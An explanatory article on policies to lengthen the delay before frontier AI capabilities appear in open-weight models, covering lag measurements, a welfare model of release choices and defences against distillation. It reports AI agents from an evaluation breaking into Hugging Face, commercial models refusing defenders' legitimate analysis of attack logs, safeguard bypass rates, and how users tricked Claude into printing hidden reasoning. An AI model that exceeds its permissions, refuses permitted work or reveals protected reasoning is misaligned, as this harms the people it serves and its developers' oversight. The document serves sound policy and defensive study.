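# Proposals to lengthen the delay before frontier AI capabilities reach open weights

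## How frontier capabilities reach open weights, and where a delay could be added

A large language model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Others keep the weights of their models on their own servers and sell access to these closed models over the internet, usually through an API (application programming interface) that takes in a customer's text and returns the model's answer. The most capable models at a given time, called frontier models, are currently closed, and open-weight models have matched them some months later, a delay known as the open-weight lag. Governments, AI companies and researchers have proposed ways to lengthen this lag, from limits on chip exports to compulsory waiting periods before publication.

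*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum of access to models, from systems only a company's own staff can use, through hosted and API access, to the release of weights, data and code together. The developer's control drops sharply when the weights go public. Before that, the developer can update safety filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or switch the model off. Afterwards, it cannot see or control the copies that others have downloaded. Those copies keep any training to refuse harmful requests, but this is weak protection because people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Some models refuse little to begin with. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese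 developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Many benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. AISI lists private hosting with no data sent to the provider, adaptation to specialised tasks, a base model that no provider can change or withdraw, and safety research that requires access to the weights, including some of AISI's own. A longer delay postpones these benefits along with the risks.

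### Measuring the lag

Testers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by running both on the same benchmarks. They take an open model's score and find how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the lag between closed and open-weight models with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model by then scored 368.

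Even this simple count depends on which dates are used. The gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and it has grown by a day each day since, as it will until a better open model appears. But Moonshot had been selling hosted access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and the lag to that launch was 52 days. For earlier releases, Raschka finds lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. It is hard to see a steady trend in these figures.

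The research group Epoch AI measures the lag with its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the average lag was three months. Its May 2026 estimate, which covers the period since January, was four months.

Estimates of the lag are longer for cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In July 2026, AISI reported a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured internally through most of 2025. The two ends of AISI's range come from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step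 attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

These figures differ partly because a model can be close to the frontier in one field and far from it in another. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. Yet *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, in the joint British and American test described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In biology the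 gap has at times been very small. Zhang recounts that before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found the model only 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. A general index is therefore a poor guide for someone worried about a particular danger, who needs to know the lag in the relevant capability.

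The choice of benchmark matters too. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are private and only four to six months behind on public ones. The likely explanation is that developers, knowingly or otherwise, train towards tests they can see. If so, estimates that lean on public benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* also arrived at a long figure, about eight months, for a leading Chinese model of April 2026. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to AISI.)

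Published estimates of the lag are also subject to statistical noise. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But the interval around its score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. The intervals for closed models also extend further above the score than below it, so part of the error is probably common to all the models and cancels out when comparing two of them. Still, a difference of a month or two between published lags may be only noise.

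All of these counts start from the day a closed model became available outside its developer. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have had the same ability in private for some time before that. In that case, the gap between what exists and what anyone can download is longer than the measured lag. With these cautions, three to four months is a fair estimate for general ability at the end of 2026, and four to seven months for hacking, but there is a real possibility that both are too low for tasks unlike the public benchmarks.

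### The routes

A company that wants to publish a model that matches a recent frontier model can train one independently. This takes many advanced chips, which are unevenly distributed. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Latecomers benefit, however, because a given level of capability gets cheaper to reproduce over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models from a year earlier or less.

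Distillation lets a developer build a capable model with fewer resources. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. Reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, are especially valuable because they show the steps as well as the result. The developer needs only API access to the stronger model, under its own name or someone else's, and chips to train its own model.

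Someone who obtains a model's weights through theft or a leak doesn't need to train a model to get its capabilities. If they post the weights publicly, the lag for that model ends that day. They may instead keep the weights private, in which case a rival has the capability but the public does not.

Know-how also spreads through published papers and employees who change jobs. Epoch AI names talent, along with distillation, as a way Chinese and open-model companies might keep up. The current proposals address this route least. Closed developers can publish less about their methods, and many do, but stopping people from moving between firms or countries would be a much larger intervention than any listed below.

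Unless a thief or leaker posts the files, a model becomes open-weight only when its developer decides to publish the weights. Developers can have ordinary commercial reasons to do so. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own computers.

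The lag can be divided into the time a developer takes to build a model of the required level and the time it then waits before publishing the model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, these were roughly 52 days and 12 days. Most of the proposed measures aim to lengthen the building time, and the rest aim to lengthen the wait.

| Measure | Route it acts on | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical defences, such as hiding reasoning traces or detecting bulk collection of answers | Distillation | Closed developers |
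| Refusing API access to firms that rival states control | Distillation | Closed developers and companies that resell access |
| Laws and sanctions against extraction, such as a place on the Entity List (the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence) | Distillation | Governments, so far mainly the American one |
| Weight security: measures that stop weights from being stolen or leaked | Theft and leaks | Closed developers and their data centres |
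| Export controls on chips and rented computing, which require a licence for supply to foreign parties | Independent training, and the training step in distillation | The US and other governments along the supply chain |
| Voluntary delay or staged release, with a few chosen users first and the public later | The decision to publish | Developers |
| Waiting periods or release reviews required by law | The decision to publish | The developer's home government |

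A waiting period can last a set time, or it can last until tests show that the model is below a capability threshold, a tested level of dangerous ability at which a rule takes effect. Closed developers can also use staged release, but for them it works by reducing the number of people who can distil a model while only chosen users have access. None of these measures works alone, because a developer cut off from one route can turn to another, and a user denied one model may find a good enough substitute.

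One reason people want the extra time is to defend against misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complete cyberattacks on its own, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, the same paper described GLM-5.3 as a downloadable model with similar abilities and reported bypassing its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI separately found that the model could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Another reason is to allow more testing before weights are released, which cannot be undone. Z.ai itself announced a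 two-week wait before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). More time for testing may help only so much, since current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators in a remark that Zhang quotes. Other people want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. They care about what the Chinese company Moonshot has built, whether or not it publishes the model, and will look to limits on chips and API access. Someone worried about criminals would be largely content if Moonshot built the same model and kept it closed under good safeguards, and would be as troubled by dangerous open weights from an American company as from a Chinese one.

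The leading open-weight models in late 2026, which set the current lag, are Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability and GLM-5.3 in hacking. Both come from Chinese companies. US law does not directly govern whether those companies publish, so the decision belongs to them and the Chinese government. An American waiting period would apply to Amazon's Ergo but not to Kimi. American policy can still affect what the Chinese companies get from American firms: chips, rented computing, access to closed models and any weights they might steal.

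## What closing one route achieves, and whom it delays

Closing one route to a capability usually adds less time than it first appears, because the other routes stay open. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) sets this out in a mathematical model of a developer deciding how to release an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. If the developer withholds the weights, everyone else has to wait until they find an adequate substitute. Commey works out how long different groups wait and when the wait does more good than harm.

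### How the routes add up

Commey gives each route a constant yearly rate. A route with a rate of 0.5 takes two years on average, and its chance of succeeding next month stays the same however long someone has waited. If the routes are independent, their rates add, and the expected wait is one year divided by the sum.

In an invented example, a company could match a frontier model through its own training at a rate of 0.8 a year, through distillation at 0.6, or through theft at 0.1. The rates add up to 1.5, so the expected wait is 8 months. Halving the distillation rate lengthens the wait to 10 months, and ending distillation lengthens it to about 13. Ending distillation therefore adds only about five months, although distillation alone would have taken 20 months on average.

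The value of closing a route also depends on which others are still open. In this example, stopping theft adds less than three weeks of delay while distillation continues, but nearly two months once distillation has ended. The company can also respond to the closure. Commey includes a simple account of effort, in which each actor weighs the value of getting the capability against the cost of pursuing it. The equations imply that an actor tries harder when its other prospects worsen, and so wins back part of the lost time.

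A constant rate of success describes training poorly, because training always takes some minimum time. With an average wait of 8 months, a constant rate implies a 12% chance of success in the first month and a 22% chance of still waiting after a year. The four lags that Raschka measured to the day of publication vary much less, from 64 to 130 days.

### When one route feeds another

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem for distillation, which mostly speeds up a company's own training and is not an alternative to it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning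 beat either alone. They could test the combination only on small models, but people who train larger ones describe the same sequence. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert writes that distilled answers go into an early stage of fine-tuning, followed by a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. Beren, whose own laboratory, Zyphra, also distils, describes distilled data in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) as a helpful start that a laboratory could replace with less efficient methods.

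In the invented example, then, distillation should raise the 0.8 for the company's own training instead of adding a separate 0.6. A shortage of chips would slow the company's training and reduce its gains from distilled answers. Ending distillation might delay the company by more than five months if it had no other way to get started, or by much less if it could pay experts to write the same kind of data.

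*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances each month through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the leader by picking up the leader's knowledge. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to pick up as the gap closes.

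Gan does not report what happens if diffusion weakens while the leader keeps advancing, but this can be calculated from the paper's equation and inputs. The follower reaches the leader's starting level in about 6 months with full diffusion, about 8 with half, and about 20 with none. Partial cuts add little delay because a slower follower falls further behind, and the wider gap leaves more for it to absorb through diffusion. If real diffusion works like this, stopping half of it would add a couple of months, and achieving most of the possible delay would require stopping nearly all of it.

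There are reasons not to rely on these numbers. Gan's diffusion covers every way that knowledge can spread, so ending distillation would remove only part of it. The inputs come from a scenario set later, after AI systems have automated machine-learning engineering. Lambert also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a wider gap may not always leave more to copy.

The delay would also differ between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with data from their own products. This matters for the open-weight lag because the models that currently set it come from Moonshot and Z.ai, which are not large technology companies like ByteDance.

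### Who finds a substitute first

Commey divides the people who might use a withheld model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, organised criminals and well-funded competitors, can steal weights, distil a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is cheap and easy to get. The third group consists of defenders spread across many organisations, including open-source maintainers, who often have few of the adversaries' options.

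The paper's central result, access inversion, is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey measures each group's time with the capability, giving less weight to later years. If r is the yearly discount rate and s is the rate at which a group finds substitutes, the group's expected discounted time is s / (r(s + r)), which rises with s. In the paper's baseline, r is 0.35, and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. Adversaries then get 2.09 discounted years with the capability and defenders get 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86, so defenders would gain more from it than adversaries would.

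This result follows almost directly from the assumption that adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. If defenders were faster, the result would reverse. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2. One year ahead, release adds 3.7 times as much expected capability to the adversaries as to the defenders. Even when adversaries are faster, release can help them more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

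Commey describes an incident in which restrictions hindered a defender. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. One incident cannot show how often this happens, as Commey acknowledges, but it does show that a longer open-weight lag could leave some defenders with weaker tools. Gomes (2026) argues more broadly in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction alone may reduce the visibility of AI use more than it reduces the risk.

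Some ways of lengthening the delay should hurt defenders less than other ways would. Better weight security should slow adversaries but not honest defenders, who do not steal weights. Delaying the publication of a strong open-weight model slows both groups, and it may be hardest on small organisations that have no other model they can run privately.

### When release does better than control

The faster adversaries can find substitutes, the less a developer achieves by withholding its model. Commey shows that, under simple assumptions about harm, there may be a threshold rate of substitution above which publishing the weights does more good than controlling access. The threshold is r × θ / (1 − θ), where θ is the net loss from release if adversaries would otherwise never get the capability, divided by the harm they would do with it.

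Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sophisticated adversaries would do 100 units of harm with the model and that the other effects of release are worth 40. The net loss is 60, so θ is 0.6. At Commey's discount rate the threshold is about 0.53 a year, so release is better if adversaries' expected wait for a substitute would otherwise be less than about 23 months. If the other effects are worth only 20, release is better only if that wait is under 9 months. Measures that slow adversaries can therefore make it better to withhold a model that would otherwise have been better to release.

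There may be no threshold at which the better choice switches between control and release. Control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes if the other effects of release are harmful on balance, and release is better even when adversaries have no substitute if its benefits exceed all the harm. In the limiting case, where a state already has an equivalent model, withholding does not reduce that state's capability, so it could be justified only by preventing misuse by others or avoiding an irreversible loss.

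### People with few substitutes

In Commey's model, the best argument for restriction is that it delays opportunistic adversaries. They cannot train or steal a frontier model, so their rate of finding substitutes is close to zero. At the baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute after a year of restriction, so release adds only 39% of the capability in expectation. For an opportunistic adversary, release adds nearly all of the capability. If there are many such adversaries, or if a few can do great damage, the harm from release can outweigh its benefits to defenders.

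Individuals would get a new capability late if everyone had to train their own model. The 2023 paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes how a capability spreads as training gets cheaper, reaching the largest spender first, then an actor with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. When the weights are published, all three can download the model on the same day. Running it can take a lot of hardware, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators for Kimi K3, but an individual can pay a company that hosts the model.

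A near-zero rate is realistic only until another developer publishes a comparable model. Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, which leaves out events that affect everyone at once, such as the release of a new open-weight model. People with no other route wait roughly as long as the open-weight lag, currently four to seven months for hacking, so a longer lag would delay them most directly. A single developer that withholds its weights can delay them only until someone else releases a comparable model.

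Commey assumes that training a published model to refuse harmful requests deters 62% of opportunistic misuse and makes defenders 13% less effective, but that sophisticated adversaries remove this training. The 62% may be too high for current models, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the harmful tasks in SaferAI's evaluation. Anthropic also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards at high rates, but this is weaker evidence because its testers have more skill and patience than a casual misuser.

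### A head start for chosen defenders

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders before anyone else. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access and argues that developers should not only prevent misuse but also help defenders use such models. Commey proposes a defender-first window, after which the developer would publish the weights with safeguards.

The window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate d, adversaries find substitutes at a rate s, and the window lasts w years, the chance of this is:

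d / (d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s)w))

If the defenders' rate, d, is 0.5 a year and the adversaries' rate, s, is 4, a one-year window has an 11% chance of succeeding. An endless window would barely help, because the chance cannot exceed d / (d + s), or one in nine here. Halving the adversaries' rate would raise the one-year figure to 18%, and doubling the defenders' rate would raise it to 20%. With Commey's baseline inputs, in which defenders need about five months on average and adversaries about thirteen, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. Money spent on faster patching may therefore provide as much protection as a longer lag.

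Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) view such windows more favourably in *The Oracle's Gambit*, using a different model. They simulate a race in which the attacker must find a flaw and build an attack, while the defender must find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. Because the defender has more steps to complete, giving both sides a better AI model increases attacks and barely helps the defender. Giving it to the defender first does help. The simulation favours a window in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on the AI models compared, and suggests about 168 days for Claude Mythos Preview.

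The length of that window depends on an assumed cost of delay and on estimates of the models' abilities, which GPT-5.1 produced while playing five expert personas. Landolt and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot get a comparable model elsewhere until the window ends. For attackers who rely on open weights, this was roughly right in the case of Mythos Preview, since the downloadable GLM-5.3 came out about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. That comparison does not cover attackers who can steal a model or build one.

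*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines the effects of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access to Mythos Preview, which began with a small group of large American firms. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, the participating firms more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the additional ones.

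This is good evidence that the firms used their head start, but weaker evidence that it prevented attacks. The share of disclosed flaws already under attack fell, mainly because more flaws were disclosed. The number under attack did not clearly change, and attacks are rare enough that the data could not rule out a moderate rise or fall. Fixing flaws may also be a bottleneck. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 additional disclosures a month. Mosk could not observe when users installed the patches, the last step in Commey's rate of deployment.

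Defenders outside the programme partly adapted. Independent researchers who had concentrated on the participating firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software. This shift spread some of the benefit beyond the participants, although Chinese and Russian firms still had no access to the model.

### How the policies compare

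Commey compares four release policies by total welfare, which counts the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and any permanent loss from released weights that nobody can withdraw. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread across ranges that Commey chose.

| Policy | What the developer does | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes immediately, with training to refuse harmful requests | 43.6% |
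| Defender-first window | Gives chosen defenders access, then publishes with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and offers hosted or gated use | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes immediately with few safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares change a great deal with the ranges, and they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access does best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where it almost ties with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. At the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years comes out slightly ahead, but Commey allowed windows of at most two years and warns against reading that length as a recommendation.

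How often controlled access does best depends heavily on the amount of opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2% in the highest. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes matters less. Controlled access does best in 25.3% of combinations where they are slowest and 12.9% where they are fastest. The share falls further, from 31.5% to 6.5%, as the assumed benefits of wider access grow. Two people who agree about how long a restriction would delay adversaries could therefore still disagree about whether to impose it.

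All the inputs are illustrative, and Commey lists six quantities that still need measuring, including how long sophisticated adversaries take to get a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm would come from attackers who would gain the capability only through a public release. The open-weight lag cannot be used to estimate the first, because a state agency may have stolen or built an equivalent model well before the public can download one.

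## Technical defences against distillation

Distillation is the route to open weights that closed developers can obstruct most directly, because it relies on answers from their own servers, which they can alter or withhold. Obstructing it is still difficult because distillers ask for much the same things as paying customers.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. The laboratory training the student collects the teacher's answers to a stock of prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks, discards the bad answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a saved answer, training adjusts the student's weights to make that token more likely, given the text before it. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai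 and colleagues point out that good prompts are costly to produce in bulk, so a shortage of prompts can limit a distillation campaign as much as a shortage of queries.

Javaheri and colleagues measured what a student model gains from a teacher's reasoning traces. Given many attempts at each problem, the student solved more problems at least once after distillation, and reinforcement learning then taught it to solve them more reliably. The traces therefore only have to be good enough for the student to solve problems occasionally, which is a serious difficulty for most of the defences.

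A laboratory can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts at problems and use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) lists further methods, such as asking the teacher to criticise and improve reasoning. It notes that every method on its list also has benign uses. For example, many ordinary software companies use a strong model to grade a weaker one.

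### What Anthropic and the US agencies disclosed

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described further campaigns by seven companies. Much of the activity targeted agentic skills, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks with tools.

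| Company | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September report | Skills or uses targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million between May and July | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
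| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million between May and July | Agentic tasks, software engineering, other long tasks |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, grading, hacking |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Coding, grading |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

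These counts are a poor guide to how much each company learned. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai over one ten-day period were used to clean up material Z.ai had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training, but its customers had chosen the questions.

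In February, Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic published an approximation of one typical prompt but not the records behind its findings, so outsiders can verify little of the attribution.

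On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The advisory is unusually specific about which models each company used and for which skills. For example, Moonshot allegedly took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

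The advisory supports Anthropic's account but is only partly independent of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) relays the advisory's description of MiniMax switching to a new model within 24 hours, which matches Anthropic's from February. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction and only infer that the Chinese government was probably aware. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so it could have contributed only to later versions. DeepSeek's researchers had rebutted earlier allegations about R1.

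### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all hide their models' full reasoning from customers, who receive a summary of it and the unaltered final answer. The model's reasoning process does not change.

Anthropic has extended this to the comments that a model writes between tool calls, which also show a student model how to work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites each comment of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase. Anthropic tested its summaries by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. The summaries clearly reduced what the students gained in agentic coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

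That test may well overstate the protection, because it stopped after fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak, freely available model reconstruct approximate reasoning from the summaries and answers, trained a three-billion-parameter student on the result, and then applied reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, this student did worse than one trained on the full traces. Afterwards, there was essentially no gap between them, and both did better than a student that had skipped distillation. The pattern was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

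The student models in these experiments were tiny by commercial standards and learned only mathematics. A laboratory near the frontier might need details that a summary leaves out, particularly for long agentic tasks, but nobody has published a test at that scale. There is good evidence that summaries make a copied transcript less useful on its own, but little evidence so far that they would hold back a laboratory that trains its model further.

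Removing the summaries wouldn't solve the problem, since the answers often have to contain the steps. For example, a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and a laboratory that wants to teach its model to write proofs needs the same steps.

### Preserved thinking

Hiding a model's reasoning also fails as a defence if users can recover it. Claude's API gives customers the full reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which they send back with their next message so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek both recovered hidden reasoning by reusing these blocks in new sessions.

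Anthropic responded, starting with Claude Fable 5.1, by making the API check that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, and Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning. On some models, including Fable 5.2, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked one, which makes it harder for a distiller to continue from a new account after a ban.

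Developers whose software rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, often to shorten it, have to adapt their programs to the check. Dropping the blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, which developers pay for. People who use Claude's own apps don't have to change anything.

Anthropic has not reported how much preserved thinking reduces distillation. The measure applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1 and three smaller models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. This leaves a gap because the resellers that serve Chinese laboratories also use API keys stolen from established customers. Even where the measure applies, distillers can still get summaries and answers, which in experiments by Javaheri and colleagues were about as useful as the full traces after reinforcement learning.

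### Detecting the traffic

None of these defences stops a laboratory from using the teacher model as a grader, because the laboratory needs only the scores. To prevent that, the provider has to recognise that a customer is using the model this way.

A single request rarely reveals distillation, but tens of thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill are much more suspicious when they come from accounts that share payment methods and are active at the same times. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for such patterns and for attempts to draw out reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest also watching for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately and for subscriptions used far more than expected for their price.

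The campaigns spread their requests across so many accounts that per-account limits are hard to use against them, and the provider has to work out that the accounts belong together. In February's figures, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges in total. Moonshot used 5,380 accounts to pass almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, or about six requests per account per day. A limit strict enough to catch that would also catch almost every genuine customer. Even at Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the average was under 900 per account, which a busy software agent could plausibly reach.

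It also has to do so quickly. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's risk report defines a successful attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and measurably improves the student. At its peak, Alibaba was collecting 10,000 exchanges about every five minutes. A transcript can contain many exchanges, but a laboratory banned after a week would still have plenty to train on. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Javaheri and colleagues conclude from the public reports that providers mostly detect these campaigns in hindsight, and they call real-time detection across many accounts very important future work.

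A provider can also act on individual requests. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect a request that looks like distillation, they pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user, according to the announcement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Requests about hacking, biology and chemistry get the same treatment. More than 95% of sessions had no such switch, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, so fewer than 5% were switched for suspected distillation. Anthropic did not say how many of those sessions involved users who were not attempting distillation.

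There is one case where blocking requests clearly hindered a distiller. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and, by Anthropic's account, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. They chose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. GLM-5.3 still became the leading open-weight model in hacking. It might have been better if Z.ai had managed to copy Fable, but the episode suggests one company's defences cause little delay while a comparable model elsewhere is easier to copy.

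That is a reason for companies to share what they detect. Anthropic says it already passes technical indicators to other laboratories and cloud providers, and the agencies want more such sharing. SecureWorld notes that the advisory does not specify who would organise the exchange or what legal protection competitors would need to take part.

### Altering the outputs

A provider could instead let the distiller collect answers that look normal but teach badly. The best-known method comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider keeps a small stand-in for the unknown student and makes a second copy, with its weights nudged in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, both copies estimate how likely each candidate is. Tokens that the worsened copy favours get a bonus:

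score = log p(teacher) / τ + λ × [log p(worsened copy) − log p(original copy)] / ε

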